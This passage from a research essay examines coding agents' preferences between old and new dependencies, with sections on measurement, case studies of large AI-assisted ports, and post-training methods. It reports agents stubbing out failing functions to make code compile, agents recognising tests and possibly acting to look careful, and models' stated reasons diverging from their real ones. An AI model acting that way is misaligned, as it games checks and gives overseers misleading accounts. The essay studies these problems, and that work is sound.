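The comparison favours the estimated weights because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions. In some settings, models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. Still, an agent's claim that it values stability would be weak evidence that it does.

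Another method is to let a model choose its work. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and carry out the ones they picked. The researchers gave each task a score so that the log-odds of picking one task over another equalled the difference between their scores. This is the same choice model with a single number in place of the weighted sum. A model would typically pick the most popular kind of question over the least popular 97% of the time. Models also strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

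Researchers could offer an agent two jobs, one to repair an old module and one to replace it, and make it do the one it picks. This would measure which kind of work the agent tends to choose, but the agent might act differently when a customer's project is at stake.

### What a neutral result looks like

The simplest definition of neutrality is an even split between equivalent options. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used this definition to test seven models on groups of five online services that could all answer the same requests. They measured the distance from an even split as

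δ = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + |P₂ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

where K is the number of options and P₁, P₂ and so on are the shares of choices that went to each. If an agent splits its choices 80 to 20 between two packages, δ is 0.30, which means that 30% of its choices would have to change to make the split even. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, even though the researchers had rotated the order of the services.

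Blankenstein and colleagues also trained a small model further on 3.5 million tokens filled with one service's description, and the model's bias towards that service's provider grew. The measure can therefore detect the effect of a change in training text, so it is useful for testing whether text causes a model's default.

An even split is too strict a definition of neutrality on novelty, though. An agent may ignore dates and always pick the package with the shorter name. Its δ would be 0.50, the highest possible for two options, but swapping the dates wouldn't change its choices. Neutrality therefore means a weight of zero on age. In the test of quiet projects, a neutral agent keeps the package equally often whether its last release was two months or three years ago. It could keep the package 95% of the time in both cases because doing so is less work.

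Small samples can also make a neutral agent look biased. An agent that picks between two packages by tossing a fair coin will have an average δ of about 0.12 over ten choices, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

Zero is only a reference point, and a sensible agent may well give some weight to the date of a package's last release. Human developers don't provide a clear standard for how much, because different communities would give it different weights and nobody has shown that the average is wise. Most projects never removed the abandoned packages they used, which may reflect good judgment in some cases and neglect in others.

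Switching to BullMQ may also be easier for an agent than for a developer. The developer has to learn it, while the agent may already be able to use it, or may be able to read the documentation in seconds. Even identical percentages can mean different things for developers and agents. If 60% of developers keep Bull, each developer may still make the same choice every time, whereas an agent that keeps it in 60% of runs on the same task is inconsistent.

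A good human baseline is also hard to get. Shen and Sood added stars to 100 of 622 new Python packages on GitHub, raising the median by 19 or 69 stars depending on the group. In a second experiment, they downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times to inflate the counts. Neither change had a detectable effect on later downloads by people. Developers may still respond to popularity, because the increases were modest, few people may have seen them, and the results rule out only large effects on average downloads.

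Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two identical functions and added a claim of over 10,000 stars to one of them. The model used that function in 57.0% of cases and the other in 51.2%, so the claim seemed to have only a small effect. This result can't be compared directly with the results for developers, because the model had to choose between two descriptions, while developers could ignore the packages altogether. A useful baseline would come from giving people and agents the same projects and requests.

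A human baseline is still essential to find out where agents' habits come from. If agents learned their stance from developers, the weight that Perl and Haskell developers give to stability and novelty should help predict how agents behave in those two languages, whether or not either group is right.

### Repeated runs and sample size

An agent can make a different choice each time it attempts the same task. In Freedman and Toni's study, two answers to the same problem agreed 73% of the time when the researchers repeated the problem or changed the order of presentation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems, a system's score also varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the benchmark. Many claimed improvements are only two or three points.

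The number of runs needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 23% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 46 independent choices for each version of the task. To detect a fall from 50% to 45%, they need about 1,560. Showing that an agent has almost no preference therefore takes far more runs than detecting a strong one.

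Advice differs on whether to repeat tasks or add new ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs of a whole benchmark per agent to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repetition could narrow the margin of error by at most 23%, and recommends two or three runs per problem and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. These recommendations are compatible because repetition measures more precisely how an agent does on a fixed set of tasks, while new tasks test whether the result holds beyond that set. A claim that a model prefers stability or novelty is about tasks in general, so variety matters more here. For the same reason, 46 runs of the web shop would not count as 46 independent choices.

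A few repeats are still useful, because an agent that keeps old packages half the time might always keep them in some projects and never in others, or it might choose at random in every project. In three runs of each task, the first kind of agent would make the same choice every time in every project, while the second would do so in only a quarter of projects. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) similarly recommends reporting how often an agent succeeds in every attempt as well as how often it succeeds at least once.

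To rank several agents by their stance, researchers also need to know how much of the variation between scores is real. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) defines the reliability of a single run, ρ, as the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the systems tested. The standard formula for the average of n runs is

ρₙ = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The paper's target is a reliability of 0.8. If a single run has a reliability of 0.3, reaching the target takes ten runs.

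More runs don't help if the wording or the harness causes the result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other influences researchers have found on models' choices, including the persona a model adopts, its reasoning settings and how the task is presented. In Amplifying's study, rewording a request changed which tool Claude Code picked most often in about a quarter of cases. Researchers should therefore write several wordings before they see any results, run each model in at least two harnesses, and check that the weight on age stays roughly the same. If it changes with the harness, they have measured the preference of the model and harness together rather than the model's own.

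### One stance or many separate habits?

Researchers can always fit a set of weights to an agent's choices, even if the agent has no general stance. To check for one, they can fit the weights on some tasks and use them to predict the agent's choices on others, as Freedman and Toni did. Ideally, the new tasks are quite different, such as Python projects when the weights come from JavaScript ones. If the predictions fail, the agent may have separate habits in each language rather than a general stance.

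Researchers can also check whether an agent's trade-offs are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent treats one more year since the last release as equal to 1.3 more files to edit, and those 1.3 files as equal to half as many downloads. It should then treat one more year as equal to half as many downloads. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, applied a similar test to models' estimates of what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The models' answers were so far from this that no single scale of value could reproduce them. The models were estimating someone else's preferences as numbers, so their own choices may be more consistent.

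Wang and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models had fewer cycles. Part of this trend comes from weaker models that often pick an option because of its position. When the researchers excluded those models, the trend was no longer clear for one of the two sets of tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises treating tests like these as diagnostics of a trained system rather than as proof of a stable set of values. A diagnostic may be enough for choosing a coding agent if it predicts what the agent will do in the next project.

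### What the agent knows

An agent's choice depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Suppose dealing with a failure of Bull would take five times as much work as moving to BullMQ now. An agent that minimises expected work should keep Bull if it puts the chance of failure below 20%. Two agents with this same preference will therefore choose differently if one estimates the chance at 10% and the other at 30%.

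Yamin and colleagues deal with this by asking the model for a probability in a separate session and using the answer when they estimate its preferences. Researchers could ask an agent how likely Bull is to stop working within two years, or when its last release came out. Badly outdated answers would suggest that the agent's choice reflects old knowledge.

Giving the agent the correct facts can change more than its knowledge, although it seems like a simpler solution. When Yamin and colleagues gave models the true probability of illness, they also deferred less often, as if they now gave more weight to the downsides of deferring. Similarly, an agent that reads in its instructions that Bull's last release is two years old may infer that the date matters.

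It therefore makes sense to run two versions of each test. In one, the request includes the date, so the result shows how much the date affects the agent's choice once the agent has seen it. In the other, the date appears only on the package's registry page, and the researchers log whether the agent opens that page. An agent that never opens the page can't be reacting to the date, even if it replaces the package and later describes it as unmaintained.

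### Invented reasons

Such explanations are unreliable in general. Freedman and Toni asked models to name the attribute that mattered most in each choice and compared their answer with the attribute that had the most influence according to the fitted weights. In the software problems, the two matched 56% of the time. Some mismatches were harmless because two attributes mattered almost equally.

The researchers removed attributes from problems where the fitted weights and the model's stated reasons differed. Removing the attribute that the weights ranked as most influential changed the model's choice in 59% of 314 cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The stated reasons were therefore of some use, but the weights were a better guide. If an agent says it replaced Bull because of the library's age, an evaluator can check by making Bull's last release recent and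 running the task again.

Freedman and Toni also included attributes that shouldn't matter, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label. Models named these as the most important in no more than 0.3% of cases. A test for coding agents could include a similar attribute, such as the colour of a package's logo. If the logo seems to matter as much as the release date, something is wrong with the test.

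A package's release date can also stand in for another property, such as compatibility. An agent may avoid an old package because it predicts the package will fail on a current version of Node.js, but use it if the tests pass. Wang and colleagues note that their task labels have the same problem. Researchers could add a version of the task in which the project's tests already pass with the old package on the current Node.js. If the weight on age then drops to zero, the agent was avoiding the package because of compatibility rather than age.

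### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Some agents in a trial run of Jiang and colleagues' refactoring study recognised that they were in a test when the user's message was just the word "refactor", repeated every round. The researchers then used a language model to play a more natural user.

Wang and colleagues consider this less of a problem for tests of preference than for tests of ability or honesty, because it is not obvious which choice would look good. That reason is less reassuring for software. An agent that finds a three-year-old package in a small, otherwise tidy project might well suspect that it is being tested on that package, and replace it to look careful. The same agent might leave the package alone in a company's project with 40 old packages.

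Researchers can make this less likely by using real projects with messy histories and by burying the choice in a longer task. They can also compare runs in which the agent mentions a test in its reasoning with runs in which it doesn't, although an agent may suspect a test without writing it down. Finally, they can check whether the weights predict the same agent's choices in public pull requests. The agents had real work to do in those requests, so weights that also predict those choices are unlikely to come from the test alone. The comparison isn't clean, though, because old packages differ from new ones in many ways and users may have asked for a particular library.

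## When is it right to prefer the new, and who should decide?

Developers have argued for decades about how much a package's age should matter. The answer depends mostly on how much work a change takes and how much damage it does if it goes wrong. Coding agents have greatly reduced the work, but they have reduced the risk much less. Some large rewrites that companies could never afford now make sense, if someone plans them and can test the result. It is much harder to justify an agent replacing a library on its own initiative.

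### A budget for new technology

*Choose Boring Technology* (McKinley, 2015) makes the best-known argument for established tools. McKinley, a former engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, imagines that every company gets about three "innovation tokens" and can't easily earn more. In 2015, writing a website in Node.js used one token, and so did choosing the database MongoDB.

McKinley's reason is that developers know how established tools fail. Every tool has both known and undiscovered faults, and a new tool has far more undiscovered ones. By "boring" he therefore means well understood, not bad or even old. PostgreSQL is boring in this sense. He advises against tools that are both boring and bad.

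He also thinks that developers underestimate upkeep. Somebody has to monitor a new database, write tests for it and understand it for as long as the company uses it, and this work nearly always far outweighs any inconvenience in building with existing tools. Etsy built its activity feeds with tools it already ran, including a job server called Gearman, although another tool might have made the work simpler. Use of the feeds then grew twentyfold over several years while nobody worked on them. By contrast, Etsy had written an extra software layer mainly to give its Python programmers something to do, and removing it took years.

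These stories all come from one company, and McKinley tells them to support his argument. He does allow exceptions, such as Etsy's adoption of a separate search engine because writing one in PHP was impractical. He advises teams to ask how they would solve the problem without adding anything, and to write down what makes that too hard. The web shop doesn't need to add anything, because Bull can already run the email jobs.

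*against innovation tokens* (2024) objects to the innovation-token model's assumptions that everyone knows which technologies are innovative and that these are inherently burdensome. If the shop's only developer has run BullMQ for years at other companies, BullMQ is the boring choice there, and an agent can't learn this from release dates in a registry.

### The case against starting again

Joel Spolsky, another co-founder of Stack Overflow, made the classic case against rewriting software from scratch in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), on his blog. His main example is Netscape, which rewrote its browser and went almost three years without a major release while it lost its market share.

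Spolsky argues that programmers call old code a mess because code is harder to read than to write. An ugly two-page function may contain fixes for bugs that took weeks of real use to discover, such as a crash when somebody pulls out a floppy disk too early. A team that starts again loses those fixes. Its members are often not the people who wrote the original code, so they are likely to repeat the original mistakes. Meanwhile, the company has nothing new to sell.

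His conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He does not object to restructuring code carefully or to rewriting the one slow part of a program. He therefore gives no general reason to keep Bull, though his point about hidden fixes still applies. The shop's older feature may contain odd-looking lines that work around a fault once found in production.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described another danger, the second-system effect, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Designers keep their first system simple because they are unsure of themselves, and save their other ideas for later. They then put all those ideas into the second system, which becomes bloated. In the same book, Brooks advised teams to plan to throw away their first version, which Spolsky considers dangerous for large commercial programs. Brooks withdrew the advice in the 1995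 edition as too simple.

Landley mostly agreed with Spolsky in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"* (2007), although open-source developers had less reason to worry about competitors. He pointed out that Linux kernel developers tend to evolve old code into new code instead of starting over.

### When old code has to go

Source code doesn't rust, as Spolsky jokes, but the world around it changes. Somebody may disclose a security hole that has been in a library for ten years, or a new version of Node.js may drop a function the library needs. The people who understood the code may leave, and a company whose program is written in an obscure language may find almost nobody to replace them.

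Some of these problems can be fixed without a rewrite. A patched release may close the security hole, and a company can train people or pay for documentation. The case for replacing the whole program is strongest when its design keeps producing the same kind of fault.

Bun, the JavaScript runtime that Claude often recommended over Node.js, had such a problem. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists crashes and leaks that kept appearing even though the team ran a memory checker on every commit and fed the program random input around the clock. Many came from using memory after it was freed, or from freeing it twice. Rust's compiler rejects most code that does this.

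Sumner, who created Bun, doesn't blame Zig, and says other Zig users don't have these bugs. Bun is unusual because it mixes memory that JavaScript cleans up automatically with memory that programmers manage by hand. The team had also planned a smaller fix, a stricter coding style in Zig, but Sumner expected it to be awkward and guarantee nothing. A rewrite was therefore a reasonable choice, though not the only one.

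### What a switch costs

A simple calculation shows how agents affect such decisions. Let L be the hours of work a switch takes, p the chance that it fails and F the hours a failure would cost. Then

expected cost = L + pF

Suppose that switching to a new library takes 40 hours and carries a 10% risk of a failure that takes up another 200. The expected time is 40 + 0.1 × 200 = 60 hours. If the new library saves 15 hours of upkeep a year, the team recovers that time in four years. If an agent cuts the switching work to 4 hours, the expected time falls to 24 hours, 20 of which come from the risk of failure. The table adds two less favourable cases.

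| | Work | Risk | Expected cost | Saved per year | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer switches | 40 h | 20 h | 60 h | 15 h | 4 |
| An agent switches | 4 h | 20 h | 24 h | 15 h | 1.6 |
| An agent switches, with a 28% risk of failure | 4 h | 56 h | 60 h | 15 h | 4 |
| An agent switches, and would also have done the upkeep | 4 h | 20 h | 24 h | 1.5 h | 16 |

An agent that raises the risk from 10% to 28% cancels out all the work it saved. This could easily happen if the owner skips the testing because the switch took so little effort.

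Agents can also maintain old software, and the last row shows the result if they reduce that work to a tenth as well. The new library then saves only an hour and a half of human time a year, so the switch takes 16 years to save as much time as it took, four times as long as before agents. People who say that agents have made rewrites worthwhile are often comparing an agent's rewrite with a human's maintenance.

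An agent could also reduce the coding work that a failure causes, but it can't do much about customers who never received their order confirmations. And the expected loss doesn't show how uneven the outcomes are. A large company can spread a 10% risk over many projects, whereas a shop with one developer might lose five weeks of work.

Faster coding weakens Spolsky's argument more than McKinley's. Much of Spolsky's argument depends on years of programming and delay, which agents can shorten. McKinley worries mainly about running a tool after someone has added it, so his argument weakens only if agents also take over monitoring and late-night repairs.

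### Two large ports in 2026

A port moves a program to another language or platform without changing what it does. Sumner ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He estimates that the model's work cost about $165,000. He thinks porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it about a year, with no other improvements to Bun in that time, so the team would never have done it.

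Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes. Up to about 64 copies worked at once. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones, so he had to change the instructions.

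Sumner's plan avoided the dangers that Spolsky and Brooks described. He asked for Rust that looked like a direct translation of the Zig, with the same architecture and as few changes in behaviour as possible. This kept the old bug fixes and left no room for ideas a designer had been saving up. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, were in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Sumner merged the port after all the tests passed on six platforms. Willison (2026) thinks that agents change the trade-off Spolsky described, but he also thinks that the test suite made the port possible.

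GitHub took a more gradual approach with the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its Copilot agents. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes how he moved it from TypeScript to Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub wanted to build the runtime directly into programs in six languages, which was difficult while it depended on Node.js. Toub ported one component at a time and the team shipped 135 releases during the migration, so users never had to wait for a finished rewrite. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks.

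The result was more than 800,000 lines of Rust, for about $120,000 in model use and three weeks of Toub's time. He estimates that before agents, a whole team would have needed a year or two. GitHub advertised this as the work of one engineer, but Jovanović (2026) says in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense. Toub's teammates reviewed the code, though no human read all of it, and they built the connections to other languages.

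The estimates of human labour come from the people who ran the ports. Sumner works for Anthropic and Toub for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so both have an interest in making agents look good. But even if they overestimated the human work several times, labour costs have still fallen a great deal. Both ports also began with a human decision and a stated reason, so they aren't evidence that agents make good decisions about when to rewrite.

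### Bun after the port

The Rust version of Bun fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version. In one test that bundled a small project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Programs also ran 2% to 5% faster.

By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. One came from a line that looked nearly identical in Zig and Rust. The Zig line used a check called "assert", which always runs the code inside it. The Rust line used a check that is removed from the finished product along with the code inside it, and this broke part of the tool that refreshes web pages during development. Another fault came from a placeholder that should have been replaced. It lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that. The tests and the reviewing agents had missed both faults.

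The 11 days also leave out the wait for a stable release. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, and Bun (2026) announced the first stable Rust version on 20 August, 14 weeks later. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a Bun user, complains that the team kept missing its announced release dates and that the gap between stable versions was the longest since 2022. He also found more than 5,000 open pull requests and counted 15,800 commits by Bun's own bot in a month, compared with 790 by Sumner.

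The port may not have caused the whole delay, because the release also contained many new features. Still, Spolsky warned about this kind of gap, although Netscape's was about ten times as long. Later figures don't show whether maintenance has become easier. On 10 October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported 166 more fixed issues, but this number doesn't separate bugs introduced by the port from older ones, and a team with thousands of bot commits will fix more of both.

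### Writing is cheap, checking isn't

An existing program is a good specification for an agent. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls the code the most faithful description of a product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day. But nobody has written down which parts of the program's behaviour matter. Engineer's Codex is enthusiastic about rewrites but concedes that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour.

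*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes how Downie moved the blogging program DasBlog to a newer Microsoft framework, starting in 2017. The program had only about 40,000 lines of code, but old links had to keep working, as did people's passwords, themes and news feeds. An agent that produced a faster, tidier blog but broke every old link would have failed.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes the same problem in a much larger system. Customers' programs reach Anthropic's models through this service, and Claude wrote a first version of its core in about a week. Proving that it matched the Python version was harder, because customers relied on quirks that no test covered. Anthropic therefore checked the new service against the existing one, and teams of agents tracked down the differences. In the cost example, this checking would be money spent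 on reducing the 20 hours of risk, where a company now has the most to gain.

Human review can also slow the work. According to a daily.dev summary of ten months with GitHub's coding agent in Microsoft's .NET project, the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. The team merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. The agent succeeded most often at cleanup and removal, in 84.7% of cases, but struggled with architectural judgment. An agent may therefore do well at removing Bull but badly at deciding whether to remove it.

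*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advert whose goal was for one engineer to convert a million lines of code in a month. The post calls it "dangerously naive" to think that a few engineers with AI could modernise millions of lines within months. Sumner's port was faster than the advert's target, at almost 1.5 million lines a month. But few old systems in banks or governments have a million automatic checks that work in any language, and without them a port at that speed would produce untested code.

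### Many agents, one default

So far the drawbacks have affected the project that makes the choice. If many agents share a default, the choice also affects people outside the project, and no single project owner has much reason to consider them.

A widely shared default can keep new tools out. *Still choose boring technology* argues that AI has given established tools another advantage, because models have learned from millions of examples of them. Choosing established tools is good advice for one team, but a new library needs early users. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 new apps a year need a job library, and that developers would choose a promising new one for 2% of them, or 200 apps. If agents choose for 80% of the apps and never pick the new library, only 40 apps will use it. The developers of 40 apps will report fewer faults and publish less code than the developers of 200 would,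 so the next models will have less to learn from.

Older projects can also lose out. An agent that drops every library with little recent activity takes away users who might have reported a bug or taken over maintenance, which helps cause the abandonment it was trying to avoid. When agents write their own code instead, neither the old library nor the new one gains a user. A language can also lose a major project through a single port, as Zig did with one whose command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month.

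Finally, a shared default concentrates failures. If every agent picks the same job library, one security hole exposes all 10,000 apps. With five equally popular libraries, a hole in one would expose 2,000. Popularity partly offsets this risk, because more people look for faults in a popular library and its maintainers often have the resources to fix them quickly.

Nobody appears to have measured how large these effects are. Agents could also help new tools, because if they make it easy to switch tools, a team risks less by trying an unproven one. Sumner remarks that choosing a programming language used to be a one-way decision for a project like Bun. This benefit depends on somebody asking the agent to consider alternatives to its default.

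Agents could preserve some variety by dividing their picks among tools that suit a project about equally well. Each project's owner would lose little, but a company with 30 projects might end up maintaining four job libraries, the kind of upkeep McKinley warns about. It would make more sense to vary the choice between companies than within one.

### The case for caution

When a request and a project leave a choice open, the agent should usually prefer the option that changes least. An owner who wanted BullMQ can ask for it later, and an agent can do most of the work. If the agent switches to it without asking and gets something wrong, customers may receive two emails, or none, before anyone notices. The owner may not even know the agent made a decision.

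This default needs exceptions, such as when an existing library has an unpatched security hole or fails on the current version of Node.js. Even then, the agent can report the problem before it replaces anything.

An empty project has nothing to preserve, so caution there means choosing a tool that many people have run in production rather than an obscure old library or a home-made queue.

### The case for local rules

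A project's own norms should override the general default. Eclipse and npm developers disagree about who should do the extra work after a breaking change, so any single rule would be wrong for one of them. The people on a project also know things that its code doesn't show. Perhaps the shop's owner runs five other sites on Bull and has one person who knows how to repair it at night. This is why McKinley wants the whole company to discuss new technology. An agent working in one repository won't know the outcome of that discussion unless somebody writes it in an instruction file.

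Agents can infer some of a project's norms from its dependency list and change history, but they shouldn't assume every old habit was a deliberate choice. If a local pattern has a problem, an agent can follow the pattern and mention the problem in its final summary. This respects the owners' choice if they made one and otherwise alerts them to the problem.

### When to ask

The people who will live with a choice are usually the right ones to make it, but every question interrupts somebody. An agent should ask when

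(1 − q) × C > a

where q is the chance that it guesses the owner's wishes correctly, C is the cost of a wrong guess and a is the cost of the interruption. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the owner would keep Bull, and a wrong guess would cost 20 hours. Guessing has an expected cost of 6 hours, so a question that takes ten minutes is well worth it. For a small test helper that somebody could replace in 15 minutes, guessing costs four and a half minutes on average, and the agent should just choose.

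The rule works only if the agent's estimates are good. An overconfident agent will ask too rarely, and one that considers only coding time will underestimate the harm from missing emails. The person answering also has to understand the question. Most shop owners can't compare Bull with BullMQ, but they can choose between a small change today with slower fixes later and paying for a day of testing now. If nobody is available to answer, the agent can build the emails on Bull and propose the switch separately.

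Model developers will still set the default for everyone who never expresses a preference, which is probably most users. Only their choices cover enough projects to affect which tools survive. But Anthropic owns Bun and OpenAI owns Statsig, so both companies have an interest in some of these choices. Model developers should therefore publish the rules they train agents to follow when choosing tools, so that outsiders can check whether the agents follow them and whether the rules favour the developers' own products.

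## How can post-training change these defaults?

Model developers can change an agent's defaults by changing the examples it imitates, the answers that raters prefer, the rewards it earns on practice tasks or the principles it learns. Little of the evidence on these methods concerns engineering preferences. Zhu, Lim and Kan found that training can reduce over-editing, and Blankenstein and colleagues made a small model favour one company's service by training it further on a description of that service. Most other studies measured how many tasks a trained model solves or whether it behaves ethically, so applying their results to engineering preferences involves some guesswork.

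### Removing examples with long edits

The simplest way to get smaller edits from supervised training may be to remove the worked examples that contain large edits. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter in *SERA* while developing a cheap way to train coding agents. A large "teacher" model, GLM-4.5-Air, worked on real Python projects, and a smaller model, Qwen 3-32B, learned from records of that work.

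To produce the examples, the researchers pointed the teacher to a random function and told it that the function had a certain type of problem, whether or not it did. The teacher changed the code and wrote a pull request describing the change. It then tried to reproduce the change, seeing only this description. Because the first instruction was vague, the teacher often restructured code or improved documentation instead of fixing a bug.

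The filter dropped examples in which the teacher changed more than 40 lines. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that the smaller model solved when trained with and without the filter.

| Source of the examples | Test problems | No filter | Edits of up to 40 lines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| SymPy | 75 | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 32.3% | 30.3% |
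| Many projects | 500 | 43.9% | 43.7% |

The filter helped on Django and SymPy but made no real difference for the general mix of projects. The drop on Sphinx amounts to less than one problem. The gains are also uncertain, since each figure is an average of three runs and the paper advises scepticism about improvements below two or three points from so few runs. When the researchers also removed examples in which the teacher's tools returned very long outputs, the gains on Django and SymPy disappeared and the Sphinx score rose to 37.1%. The best filter may depend on the project, or some of these differences may be noise.

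For the general mix, the filter removed 2,036 of 7,400 examples without noticeably hurting benchmark performance, so the long edits seem to have taught the model little that the benchmark measures. But Shen and colleagues counted solved problems and didn't report whether the filtered models made smaller edits. A limit of 40 lines would also let through a 35-line repair of a one-line bug. Developers who want smaller edits could instead plant bugs with a known smallest fix and keep only the examples whose fixes come close to it.

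Another of their results suggests that a company could change its agent's stance without noticing. Models trained on the teacher's first attempts scored about the same as models trained on its second attempts, although the two sets contained very different kinds of work. An agent trained on a lot of refactoring and one trained on hardly any might therefore get the same benchmark score but have quite different habits.

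Shen and colleagues also present their method as a way for companies to train an agent on private code. After training on 8,000 examples from Django, at a cost of about $1,300, the smaller model did about as well on Django as its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. Because the examples show what the teacher does with a company's code, the model would mostly learn the teacher's preferences rather than those of the company's engineers. To teach the engineers' preferences, the company would need examples of changes they had accepted or rejected.

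### Comparing two answers

Preference training can target needless changes more precisely, because the two answers being compared can differ only in those changes. Suppose the web shop's owner asks for the background email job. Answer A adds it to Bull in 12 lines. Answer B contains the same 12 lines and another 48 that rename the older feature's functions and split one of them in two. Both pass the tests, and the rater prefers A.

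A common method called direct preference optimisation trains the model to reduce

L = −log σ(βm)

where

m = log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))

Here π(A) is the probability the model now gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability before this training, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The margin m measures how much training has favoured A over B. A smaller β lets the model move further from its original behaviour.

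At the start m is 0, so L is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, m rises to log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, L then falls to 0.63.

Because B begins with the same 12 lines as A, the terms for those lines cancel. Training therefore changes only whether the model stops there or goes on to the older feature. If A also had clearer comments or used a different library, the model would learn those differences too, and nobody could tell which one the rater had cared about.

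The model could learn to stop early on every task, so some pairs should favour the longer answer, for instance when the older feature contains the same fault as the code the owner complained about. Raters also need to distinguish needless code from useful extras, because marking down every additional line would train the model to leave out the tests that agents add, which often catch bugs.

Pairs about libraries are harder to rate because Bull and BullMQ are both reasonable ways to run an email job, whereas renaming functions adds nothing to one. A rater choosing between two working versions of the shop, one with each library, can only apply a personal view of how much stability matters. Developers could write down a single view for all raters to apply, which would at least let others criticise it.

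### Charging for extra lines

In reinforcement learning, the developer can add a penalty for size to the reward for passing tests. Suppose r is the number of lines in a reference patch, usually the one the project's own developers wrote, and n is the number in the agent's patch. A patch that fails the tests earns 0. One that passes earns 1 if it is no longer than the reference, and otherwise

R = 1 − 0.1 × (n / r − 1)

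If the reference has 10 lines, a 12-line patch is 1.2 times as long and earns 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. A 60-line patch is six times as long and earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

Many training programs compare each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task, and make the above-average ones more likely. The table shows four attempts that all pass.

| Lines changed | Reward for tests alone | Reward with the penalty | Difference from the average |
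|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.98 | +0.165 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.98 | +0.165 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.015 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.315 |

If only passing tests is rewarded, all four attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, it learns to write shorter patches. Some training programs also divide each attempt's difference from the average reward by the spread of the rewards. When every attempt passes, a penalty of 0.01 per multiple then has the same effect as one of 0.1, because the spread shrinks along with the differences. A developer who lowered the penalty as a precaution would therefore change nothing on these easy tasks.

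This reward also penalizes necessary refactoring. Suppose the same fault exists in five places, but a customer has reported only one, and the reference patch fixes that one in 10 lines. An agent that moves the shared code into a single function and fixes all five places in 60 lines earns 0.5, while an agent that copies the reference patch earns the full reward and leaves four faults in the program.

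The penalty can favour patches that are less likely to work. A 12-line patch that passes 60% of the time earns 0.59 on average, while a 60-line patch that always passes earns 0.5. The short patch earns more as long as it passes more than about 51% of the time. A passing patch of 110 lines earns nothing, the same as a failure, and one of 200 lines earns −0.9. On a task that really needs 200 lines, the agent would learn to give up. A developer could prevent that by setting a minimum reward, such as 0.5, for any patch that passes, and could reduce the other problems by leaving tests out of the line count and writing more than one reference patch.

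Measures based on similarity to the reference have different faults. Shen and colleagues compared patches using line-level recall, the share of the reference patch's lines that also appear in the agent's patch. Across 1,036 benchmark runs, recall closely tracked the share of problems solved, and they suggest it as a lightweight substitute for running tests. As a reward, though, recall would not discourage extra code, because a 60-line patch that contains all 10 reference lines has a recall of 1.

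Precision, the share of the agent's lines that appear in the reference, would be only 1/6 for that patch. F1, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.29, compared with 0.91 for a 12-line patch that contains the whole reference. But a correct 10-line fix that shares no lines with the reference would score 0. Such a reward trains the agent to imitate one developer's code, including that developer's habits.

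Rewards could also address stale versions. Training a model to write version 7 of a GitHub Actions step would help only until version 8 came out, so rewarding the model for looking versions up makes more sense. A training task could use a private registry whose latest version number changes between attempts, so that a number recalled from memory would usually be wrong. Some tasks should use projects that can't run the latest release, like the one that had to run on Java 7. Otherwise, the agent may learn to upgrade everything regardless of the consequences.

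### Explaining why

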